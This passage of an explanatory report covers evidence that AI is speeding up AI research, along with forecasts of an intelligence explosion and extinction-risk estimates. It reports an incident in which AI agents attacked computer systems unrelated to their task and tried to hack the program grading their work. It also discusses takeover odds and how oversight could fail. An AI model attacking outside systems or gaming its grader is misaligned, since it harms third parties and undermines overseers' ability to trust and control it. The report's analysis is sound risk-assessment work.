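Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the omissions as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

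METR also disclosed some limits on its independence. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

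*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The agreement between these figures is only partly reassuring because they all come from Anthropic's data.

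People still do the most important work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Here too, the analysis behind the finding is not public.

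A one-year average can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of the year. In an explosion, progress would go from twice the old pace to three times and then five, at shorter and shorter intervals, but METR has so far reported only one increase.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

A doubling of overall progress may reflect a much larger increase in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up human researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts. The estimate starts from METR's doubling and has three steps.

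The calculation starts from the assumption that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If training compute and better algorithms each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, algorithms must improve three times as fast for that growth to double. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

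Cotra next assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, as in the square-root formula. If AI speeds up only the labour, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speedup, so making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. At the old pace, hiring and new chips offset this. At twice the pace, Anthropic uses up its easy ideas faster, but its human workforce grows no faster, so AI has to provide an ever larger uplift to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about ten after several months, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

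Cotra compares an uplift of ten to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is a bigger gain than giving every researcher a team of ten, because people in a team have to coordinate and often duplicate each other's work. Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speed-up by hiring, however many people it added.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, and compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms need to improve only 1.8 times as fast. The labour uplift is then 3.2, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra's range of four to nine falls to 2.8–5.2 if labour counts for two thirds of algorithmic research instead of half, and rises to 8–27 if it counts for one third.

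Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculation, but this is weak support. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Researchers may overestimate the uplift if they notice that code takes an hour instead of a day but overlook that the experiment still takes a week.

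The same arithmetic limits the effect of a further uplift. If another tenfold increase in the labour uplift made researchers 100 times as fast, and experiment compute did not change, algorithms would improve ten times as fast as they used to. With equal contributions from compute and algorithms, overall progress would be 5.5 times the old pace, which would still fit more than five years of progress into one. Cotra expects the uplift to keep growing as models improve, so future progress depends on how quickly it grows compared with the difficulty of finding new ideas.

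### Can AI do the work, and can the chips run enough of it?

In the simple growth model, enough copies of a weak AI can replace any researcher. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. Efficiency here also includes improvement at tasks AI can already do.

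Greater efficiency alone would not make AI progress run away, because the tasks only people can do would eventually limit it. Tadepalli assumes that one kind of research task can replace another only to a limited extent. Under that assumption, if AI could do half the tasks, even an unlimited number of AI workers would raise research output to at most about six times what people produce alone. Greater capability is not enough by itself either. If AI learns to do more tasks but each chip does no more work, the company only spreads the same AI workforce across more tasks.

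A self-sustaining explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both measures, and the lower of the two determines how fast progress eventually accelerates. Tadepalli estimates each return by dividing its growth rate by the growth of research effort, and adjusts for how well tasks can replace each other. Efficiency grew an estimated 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The logarithms of these growth factors are 0.92 and 0.86, so the return is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. At that return, doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling in efficiency that the loop needs.

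For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons and the time people take to do the tasks in METR's test suite. Tadepalli estimates from these that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before, and attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to more training compute. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the threshold.

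Both figures are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the data are noisy and come from past AI development.

The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning its true value would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year, partly because they measure different things. The lowest includes only improvements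 that work equally well at every model size, while the highest is based on the falling price of running open-weight models.

Tadepalli leaves out the compute that experiments need, which probably makes an explosion look more likely than it is. In the model, AI that chooses research directions better than any person could appears only as a gain in efficiency, which may make an explosion look less likely than it is. The model's main efficiency data end in November 2025, just after the start of the speed-up that METR measured. Faster progress since then does not by itself imply higher returns, because AI was also adding to the research effort.

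### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

Less than six weeks before METR published its assessment, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop was much too weak to run away. His central claim is that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and accepts that his forecast could be wrong.

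METR's findings are hardest to reconcile with Naam's point that there were no signs of acceleration. The best estimate for Anthropic is now 1.9 times the earlier rate, and the estimate that includes all developers is 1.4 times. The lowest of METR's alternative results, 1.1, would mean little acceleration, but METR's overall judgment is well above that. A weaker version of Naam's point still holds, since even a doubled pace over one year is far from runaway growth.

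Naam also argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain it. Cotra assumes something similar in the last step of the uplift calculation. At Anthropic, however, AI seems to have done more than maintain the pace, because progress doubled without faster growth in training compute. Training compute did keep growing, so METR's result does not show that AI could sustain the pace on a fixed number of chips, which is the case the explosion models describe.

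Naam's arguments about diminishing returns hold up better. He says that impressive AI numbers turn into much smaller gains in research, and at Anthropic, eight times as much code per engineer accompanied only about twice the progress. Similarly, in Cotra's calculation, a tenfold labour uplift only doubles progress. One reason, according to *Lossy self-improvement*, is that companies get more repetition and wasted work as they put more AI agents on a problem. Naam's observation that AI is already superhuman in some narrow fields without causing an explosion also stands. So does the general point that ideas get harder to find, although METR saw nothing likely to stop further acceleration in the next year.

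Naam's warning that real research is harder than benchmarks still partly holds. METR's figures cover well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to broader work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. But building a better model is itself real research, so if METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, AI was already useful for that work despite its weaknesses.

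METR's published findings cannot test Naam's claim that the loop is five to ten times too weak, because AI can double the pace of research without making the loop self-sustaining. In Tadepalli's simulations, the median return on the weaker of the two measures is 0.99, just below the threshold of 1, and the 95% interval goes down to 0.44. If experiment compute matters as much as labour, the threshold rises to about 2. The loop would then be too weak by a factor of two at the median and 4.5 at the bottom of the interval, and the second figure is close to Naam's range. The comparison is rough because Naam and Tadepalli measure the loop's strength differently, but it shows that much of their disagreement could be about how much experiment compute matters.

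Naam also cites OpenAI's data as evidence that the loop is weak. METR's work at Anthropic does not directly address this claim. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell rapidly in 2026, but that may have been a recovery from failed training runs, so it is not clear evidence of a stronger loop.

Naam's call for better data has become more pressing. Tadepalli's model depends most on the rate of efficiency progress, and the need for compute to run experiments could reverse its result. Anthropic has data on both questions, but it redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

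## How do forecasters weigh the scenarios, and how reliable have they been?

In November 2026, well-known forecasters put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% to more than 50%. Most forecasts since early 2025 had underestimated AI progress, and some forecasters had brought their dates forward by a year or more in the previous three months. METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted many of these changes, so any errors in it also affect the new forecasts.

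The forecasts also concern different milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses three of the most common:

- An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
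- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

"Superintelligence" usually means something stronger still, but people use the word loosely.

### *AI 2027* and its grade

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year when they wrote the scenario, but that their median dates, by which they thought the milestones were as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. The medians were later because AI could take decades longer than expected but cannot arrive in the past. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) calculated dates for superhuman coding AI to support the scenario. Within weeks, Lifland revised the calculation in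 response to feedback, and the dates moved noticeably later.

The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Different ways of averaging the grades gave results from 58% to 84%. With more data, the team raised its estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

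The team graded itself, and one of the quantities it graded was its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research. That estimate lagged well behind the scenario, mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the starting level.

### The April and August updates

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
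| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mostly to METR's time horizons, which were doubling faster than the team had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he estimated, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

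In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially:

months to automated coder = D × log₂((U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1))

D is the number of months the gain takes to double. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure the team derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date becomes November 2027. With a present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, it becomes spring 2030. Outsiders cannot directly measure the present uplift or the doubling time.

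The full model gave similar dates whether the team used time horizons, uplift or revenue, which the team found somewhat encouraging. The agreement was weaker support for those dates than it looked, because the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods. Lifland and Kokotajlo also remained very uncertain. Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030.

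### The November forecast

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed more, because Lifland had not expected even an automated coder until about 2030.

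METR's report on Anthropic influenced the team more than any other evidence. The team used it to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this measure five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The team then used six methods to estimate dates, including a toy model by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought.

| Method | How it works | Superhuman AI researcher |
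|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Projects recent progress in a straight line until AI is good enough at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Projects the speed-up that staff report along an exponential curve | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's record of how much research AI does at each level of independence | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Extends the growing uplift that comes with each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
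| Davidson's toy model | Assumes that better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The forecast is much less certain than the roughly 16-month spread of these dates suggests, because each date is a central estimate with its own wide range. Most of the methods also depend on data from Anthropic, so if those data exaggerate the speed-up, most of the dates are too early. But the first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automated research, which could make their dates too late.

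### Why did the August model miss the speed-up?

Kokotajlo's version of the August model was the most aggressive, and even it put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%. A good forecaster will still see a 4% event about once in 25 tries, so the miss could have been bad luck. It should nevertheless reduce confidence in the model. Suppose someone was 80% sure in August that the model was sound, and thought that if it wasn't, the true chance of such a speed-up was 30%. Their confidence in the model after the miss should be:

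(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 35%

The 80% and 30% are only illustrative, but the calculation shows how much one surprise can matter.

The model may have been more wrong about the present than about the future. In August, Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, although responses to an April survey of Anthropic staff had averaged 4. There were good reasons to discount the survey, including a METR study that found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. But by Cotra's method, with equal weights at each step, speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold takes almost six times as much research labour. So if METR is right about Anthropic, the team badly misjudged how much AI was already doing inside the company.

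The measurement could also be wrong. At the low end of METR's range, progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, so AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.24. A forecaster who sees a result this unexpected should doubt both the model and the measurement, and choose an estimate between the model's prediction and the measured value. The team's filtered model instead assumes the 1.7 is correct.

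The filtered model keeps the August model's structure and inputs but discards every simulated future that does not match the November estimate. The few futures that remain were very unlikely under the August model, and their median date is February 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. The team could not establish why the August model had failed, and it published quickly because it considered the subject urgent.

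The November forecast needs wide error margins in both directions. Expecting everything sooner because of the August miss would be a mistake, since the team's 2025 scenario had looked too fast for most of the time since its publication.

### Most forecasts have been too slow

Other forecasters also underestimated recent progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months generally happened within six to 18 months.

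Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" model estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by comparison with biology, and predicted a median date of 2053. Davidson's 2023 version allowed for AI that improves itself, which brought the date forward to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, even 2043 now looks rather late, though Cotra's biological comparisons have held up well. A model can therefore estimate correctly how much computing a milestone requires and still get the date wrong, because it assumes the wrong rate of progress.

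This record is a reason to take early dates seriously, but it cannot show whether progress will take off or plateau. Someone who always predicted faster progress would have done well since early 2025 and would keep doing well until a plateau began.

### What do surveys and panels add?

Expert panels give much lower odds of disaster than the most worried individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites a survey of experts who thought an AI-related catastrophe had a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. It contrasts this with Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. The institute now also collects forecasts from leading AI models, the best of which are approaching superforecasters in accuracy. Matching superforecasters may not help much on this subject, since they were among those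 who underestimated AI most.

METR's pilot survey with the institute (METR, 2025) asked a more precise question about takeoff. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. This wording separates how soon AI will be able to do research from what would happen afterwards. The doubling METR later estimated at Anthropic would not meet the threshold. The survey had only 18 respondents, so each made up more than 5% of the sample.

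A much larger survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, described in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (July 2026), asked foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. The experts disagreed widely about the most advanced AI, but almost all thought governments were failing to keep pace. Because the respondents were foreign policy experts, the results are better evidence of policy opinion than of the likely speed of AI research.

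The OECD's experts gave no probability for a plateau, but the AI Futures Project's August forecasts imply an upper limit. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070. A stall below that level until then is only one way this could happen, so Lifland's probability for such a stall was at most 10%. By the same reasoning, Kokotajlo's probability for a stall lasting until April 2030 was at most 10%. These limits don't cover a halt imposed by policy, because the forecasts assume developers go as fast as technically possible. They also don't cover a plateau that begins after AI has automated coding. Other forecasters may well give a plateau better odds than this group, which expects fast progress.

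### Different forecasters, different milestones

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave some of the most alarming forecasts of November 2026. He gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance that AI actually takes over within the year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If both figures assume the same conditions, he thinks an AI that powerful would have about a 30% chance of taking over within the year. He also gave a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome, with no one-year limit, if companies press ahead as fast as they can (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

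Even the 10% estimate, which covers a shorter period, is more than 30 times the expert panel's figure for 2030. A takeover and an "AI-related catastrophe" are different events, and the panel answered before METR's November report, but these differences seem too small to explain the whole gap.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI lacked basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still thinks this limits how useful current models are at work, but he expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also criticises people for changing their forecasts so sharply in November, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress for months.

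Tadepalli, whose simulations produced an explosion in about half of runs, was among the sceptics. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and provide little evidence about the step from there to TED-AI. That step may need data from fields such as management, where success is harder to check. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly treats the report as strong evidence for early automation of AI research but only moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards.

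Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, and METR did not rule this out as an important cause. In one model, doubling that computing power from its usual level would make progress 1.24 times as fast even without more help from AI. Staff who say AI makes them many times faster may also be overestimating its effect. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI surveyed its researchers, the typical answer implied that AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast.

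The OpenAI survey is weaker evidence than Tadepalli suggests. Researchers said what they would give up to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out the help they already got from GPT-5.2. The point about computing power for experiments is stronger, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil is sceptical about both the timing and the speed of an intelligence explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil still expects fast progress, including AI in 2027 that can beat any game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

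| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | Likely |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Within a year | About 33% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10% |
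| Kokotajlo | Explosion to AI better than any expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | Explosion to AI better than any expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Expected |
| Erdil | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% |

Some of these forecasts sound very different but are compatible. Someone who thinks AI research is much easier to automate than other work could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 but not TED-AI until the 2030s.

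### Deep uncertainty without equal odds

The uncertainty is deep because forecasters disagree about the model itself, and small changes to it matter a great deal. A wide spread of forecasts would not be enough, since forecasters who agreed on one model could still get a wide range of dates from it. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changed the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves only a sixth as fast at judging whether a better test score reflects something of real value. This moved the date for TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029.

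The forecasts are also unstable. The AI Futures Project changed its dates by a year or more in under three months. Tadepalli endorsed most of METR's findings at first, then grew more doubtful within the same month. Large revisions are reasonable after strong evidence, but they show that a government can infer little from today's probabilities about what forecasters will estimate in six months.

Shared evidence makes agreement among forecasters less informative. If ten forecasters make independent errors of similar size, averaging their forecasts cuts the typical error by 68%. If each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it by only 9%. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is probably high for forecasts that rely on METR's report. Most forecasters cannot check the result they all rely on because of Anthropic's redactions.

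The OECD's four scenarios are not equally likely. Measured progress had not stalled by late 2026, METR found a speed-up at Anthropic, and forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Continued or faster progress over the next year or two is therefore much more likely than a stall that has already begun. Giving each scenario a 25% chance would also make the odds depend on how the OECD happened to divide them. If it had combined "stalls" and "slows", equal odds would cut their joint chance from a half to a third without any new evidence.

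The probability of an explosion before 2029 is better given as a range, such as 20% to 50%, than as a single number. Erdil and Kokotajlo did not think their estimates were very far apart, and they agreed that society needs a serious plan in either case.

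## If AI stopped improving, how much of the extinction risk would go?

If AI stopped improving for good near its late-2026 level, most of the extinction risk would probably disappear, because the main arguments for that risk concern systems far more powerful than today's. If progress stopped for twenty years and then resumed, most of the risk would only be delayed. In both cases, existing systems could still do serious damage.

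People who give high odds of extinction usually have future systems in mind. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. He explained, in a passage quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for giving it goals compatible with what people want. Such a plan would be unnecessary if AI never reached superintelligence.

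### The two-premise argument

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for extinction risk to two premises:

1. AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

"Extremely powerful" means able to threaten humanity's survival. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not cover a world where AI holds political power but leaves people largely free in their private lives. The philosophers consider the next few thousand years, much longer than most AI forecasts cover.

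Some researchers accept both premises almost without reservation. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, give the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask how each premise could turn out false, and find four main ways for humanity to survive:

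- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people can reliably detect it and switch it off.

Either plateau would make the first premise false, and alignment or oversight would make the second false. The philosophers doubt that people can rely on alignment, because companies will build AI workers to compete on their behalf, and because AI and people may need the same resources. They object to oversight mainly because it has to work for so long. A 0.1% chance of disaster each year adds up to a 63% chance over a thousand years, and every safety measure depends at some point on a fallible person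 or device.

### Could science stop AI below the danger line?

One argument for a technical plateau is that superintelligence may not make sense, because intelligence combines many abilities, such as learning and planning, and there may be no single scale on which an AI could be far above people. Even if this is right, it reduces the extinction risk only a little, because an AI can be dangerous without ranking higher on a general scale. Bostrom also points out that a mind with ordinary human thoughts, running a trillion times faster, would be superintelligent in a clear sense.

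Cappelen and colleagues raise three objections to relying on a technical plateau for safety. AI that matches people could improve itself further. AI that never surpassed people could still be dangerous if, for instance, millions of human-level systems ran much of the economy and controlled weapons. Scaling laws and investment in AI suggest that human-level systems are coming soon. Sceptics reply that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human text to train on. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such obstacles may hold AI back for decades but probably not for millennia.

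Later events have strengthened the third objection. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193* that in November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. But a technical plateau might be more useful to a government than the philosophers' long timescale suggests. A barrier that lasted thirty years would fail as a survival story, yet it would cover the whole career of most people now planning for AI.

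The level at which AI stops improving matters as much as whether it stops. Cappelen and colleagues use "technical plateau" only for cases where AI remains too weak to destroy humanity, whether on its own or by helping a terrorist group. Progress could also stop above that level, in which case AI capability would have plateaued but most of the danger would remain.

### Could humanity agree to stop?

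A ban would have to last for thousands of years to count as a survival story, so successive governments would have to keep preferring it. They could allow present systems and forbid stronger ones, but the line between them would be unclear. Banning all machine learning, or even programming languages, would be clearer but would mean giving up much more. Enforcement might come from a treaty like the one against chemical weapons, a taboo like the one against human cloning, or control of the specialised chips that large models need.

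Cappelen and colleagues expect several obstacles to halting AI progress. Decision-makers do not agree that AI threatens human survival. Governments and companies want what more powerful AI could give them, and a ban will be harder to accept once daily life depends on AI. Even a developer convinced of the danger gains little by stopping alone, because its rivals will continue and everyone shares the risk they create.

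The disagreement about danger has narrowed. The philosophers illustrate it with an interview in which Amodei said there was no emergency yet, only a line on a graph that a few people believed in. But in September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that heads of other large AI companies also supported a slowdown. The race remains a much bigger obstacle. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports that two months later Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

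A ban could result from public debate or from future AI systems persuading people to stop, but Cappelen and colleagues focus mostly on accidents. An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if no simple fix would have prevented it. The Hindenburg disaster ended the airship industry, and nuclear accidents made reactors much harder to build, though neither technology has been held back for anything like a thousand years. Other harms have not led to bans. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and no government has banned either.

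The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 was a small test of this idea. According to Amodei, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed individual agents for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. AI clearly caused the incident, but nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei proposed outside evaluators and a slower pace, but not a ban, which is roughly what the philosophers would predict after a small accident that looks repairable.

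Their view of accidents has the uncomfortable implication that preventing a disaster could make extinction more likely. Suppose a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. No ban follows, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. By preventing the first disaster, the measure would have removed humanity's chance of a ban. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since any particular accident may do little to bring about a ban. They recommend preparing to use the accidents that do happen to build support for one. Past disasters have restrained technology only briefly, so this would probably bring a pause of years or decades.

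### From survival stories to a probability of doom

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

P(doom) = (1 − T) × (1 − C) × (1 − A) × (1 − O)

T is the chance of a technical plateau. C is the chance of a cultural plateau if there is no technical one, A is the chance that alignment works if neither plateau happens, and O is the chance that oversight works if there is no plateau and alignment fails. The philosophers try several sets of values for these chances.

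| Outlook | T | C | A | O | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Trusts alignment most | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Trusts a ban most | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Differences in the estimates for each layer multiply, so the pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working gets a probability of doom between 32% and 81% (the paper's lower figure of 24% is an arithmetic error). The philosophers think their objections rule out strong optimism and leave a risk of at least 5%. Even with an 80% chance of a plateau, alignment and oversight together must work at least 75% of the time to keep the risk at 5% or less.

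The table also shows how much each outlook relies on a plateau. If the moderate optimist learned that neither plateau would happen, their probability of doom would rise from 6.25% to 25%. For the person who trusts alignment most, it would rise only from 21.6% to 30%.

People who use this method can easily underestimate the risk by forgetting that each probability is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is easy to control, so that alignment and oversight each work 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is hard, so that each works 10% of the time. Each then has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that both fail is 41%, not the 25% you get by multiplying the two, because a failure of alignment is a sign that control is hard. Replacing 25% with 41% would raise the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to about 10%.

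Cappelen and colleagues compare their model to tossing four weighted coins. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The two views are compatible if the weights of the coins can change. Safety research could raise A and O, and a treaty could raise C. A P(doom) estimate is therefore a forecast of human choices as well as technology, and it goes out of date when those choices change.

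### Adding up the risk across scenarios

The four-layer model assumes that a plateau lasts for thousands of years and removes all the risk. A plateau that ends, or one that leaves dangerous systems in use, needs a different calculation:

total risk = Σ P(scenario) × P(catastrophe if that scenario happens)

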